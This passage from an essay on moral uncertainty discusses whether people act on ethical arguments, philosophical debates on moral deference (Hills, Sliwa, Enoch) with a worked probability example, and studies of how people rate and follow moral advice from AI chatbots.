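Many students who had reached the conclusion didn't follow it very closely, either. Some had agreed that they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month, but meat still made up 32 percent of their larger purchases.

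The class on charity should also make Jane cautious about expecting one argument to work like another. Students who had read Singer's article were less inclined to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries than students who had read about meat. Perhaps they resented the criticism or realised how much he was asking them to give up.

### What do people do with their doubts?

Jane is unsure whether geese matter, with a credence of 49 percent, and people might handle doubts differently from settled opinions. In a doctoral dissertation in psychology, *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, Theisen (2024) tested whether people without philosophical training think about moral uncertainty as philosophers do. He found that they distinguish fairly clearly between doubts about facts and doubts about values, but that their ideas about what makes a moral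 claim true didn't fully match the assumptions behind the philosophers' theories.

Theisen's third finding, from a study with the philosopher James Andow, was that people didn't treat ignorance of a moral truth as an excuse when assigning blame. He takes this as a reason to doubt that people think moral uncertainty should affect decisions at all. If they don't, they would agree with Harman and Weatherson.

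The inference isn't very secure. Someone might refuse to excuse Jane because they think a person in doubt should be careful, as Guerrero's principle about killing requires. People's views about blame also don't show what they do when they are unsure themselves.

Theisen points out that existing experiments on moral dilemmas can't show this either, because they don't separate how important people think a consideration is from how sure they are about it. Suppose one person is certain that a rule has an importance of 10, and another thinks its importance is equally likely to be 20 or 0. If both maximise expected choiceworthiness, they will give the rule the same weight, and a psychologist who sees only their choices can't tell them apart.

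He finds the same problem in a 2022 study by Guzmán and colleagues, who offered people compromises in dilemmas that usually have only two options. People often chose a compromise, such as sacrificing fewer people and saving fewer in return. They may have thought the compromise was right or been hedging between two answers. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask how confident they were in each moral claim, then change that confidence without changing the stakes.

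### Taking someone's word for it

Jane could also adopt someone else's conclusions instead of reaching her own. Moral deference means adopting a moral belief because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. In a 2009 paper, Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable instead of thinking about the questions herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

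Hills accepts that Eleanor might know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she doesn't understand why. Someone who understood could explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to a new case. Eleanor might have to call her friend again if a waiter offered her shrimp. Hills also thinks an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Eleanor refuses a steak because her friend told her to, whereas a person with moral understanding would refuse it because of what happened to the cow.

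Sarah McGrath has emphasised another difficulty, that people have no independent way to identify moral experts. Jane had the same problem when she tried to identify her peers.

Paulina Sliwa defends moral deference. People often ask their friends for moral advice, such as whether a promise still binds them, and nobody finds this strange. When deference does seem odd, she thinks the problem is often what it reveals about the person. If Jane had to ask whether it was wrong to kick a dog for fun, we would worry about her, but not because asking is a bad way to find out. Sliwa also thinks an act has moral worth if a person does it because she knows it is right and wants to do what is right, a condition Eleanor could meet.

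In a 2014 paper, Enoch defends deferring to another person's moral judgment by appealing to the interests of the people a mistake would harm. He imagines having to vote on whether his country should go to war. He knows that he tends to support such wars at first and regret it later, while a friend has usually been right from the beginning. If he votes by his own judgment in order to act with understanding, he makes it more likely that people will die in an unjust war, and he thinks he has no right to impose that risk on them.

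A smaller case shows how the risk changes. Suppose Jane's aunt has left her to divide some savings between two cousins, one of whom nursed the aunt for years. If the carer deserves more, an equal split wrongs him, and if he doesn't, an unequal split wrongs the other cousin. There is no cautious option like the risotto. Suppose Jane is right about such questions 60 percent of the time and her friend Ruth is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. In 100 decisions of this kind, we would expect:

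| | Jane is right | Jane is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is right | 48 | 32 |
| Ruth is wrong | 12 | 8 |

If Jane always follows her own judgment, she wrongs someone 40 times, and if she always defers to Ruth, she wrongs someone 20 times. They disagree in 44 cases, and Ruth is right in 32 of those. So when Ruth disagrees with her about the cousins, Jane has a 73 percent chance of wronging one of them if she ignores Ruth and 27 percent if she defers.

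McGrath would ask how Jane could know these figures. Jane doesn't need to know them exactly. If she thinks it equally likely that Ruth is right 80 percent of the time or only 50 percent, Ruth's expected accuracy is 65 percent, and deferring is still slightly safer. But Jane needs some evidence that Ruth is the better judge. Enoch's evidence is that he came to agree with his friend after earlier wars. That is reasonable evidence if new facts changed his mind, but much weaker if his friend is just persuasive.

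Enoch is right about the decision itself, because neither cousin has any reason to accept a worse chance of fair treatment so that Jane's choice can have more moral worth. Hills's point matters more over a lifetime, because Jane will face decisions when Ruth isn't there. Jane can divide the money as Ruth advises and also ask for Ruth's reasons.

Few studies have tested whether people act less readily on a conclusion they have taken from someone else. In the follow-up on meat, students whose teaching assistants revealed that they were vegetarians condemned factory-farmed meat more than students whose assistants revealed that they weren't. More of them also pledged to avoid it for a day (31 percent, compared with 20 percent). Purchases fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the assistants' example may have affected what students said more than what they bought. The numbers are too small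 for much confidence in these findings.

### Advice from AI systems

Jane could also ask a chatbot. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who wrote about honour and slavery. On average, the participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

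The ratings measure perceived expertise. Nobody had a list of correct answers, so the ratings can't show whose advice was more accurate. People may have responded to a patient tone or a thorough explanation, which a bad adviser could also provide.

Tests of consistency can at least expose some errors in language models' moral advice, as they can in people's intuitions. Later in 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that most of the language models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so the models gave opposite advice depending on whether the question asked about doing something or not doing it. Models released since then may be more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

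People can follow advice whether or not it is accurate. In a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, people read advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five, and their judgments moved towards that advice. Most of them said they would have reached the same judgment without it.

Those were judgments about imaginary trolleys. In a 2024 paper, Margarita Leib and colleagues tested actual behavior by paying people according to the die roll they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people lie more, but advice that encouraged honesty didn't make them lie less. It made no difference whether a person or an AI system had written the advice. If the same is true of food, a chatbot that tells Jane the foie gras is fine is more likely to change her order than one that tells her it is wrong.
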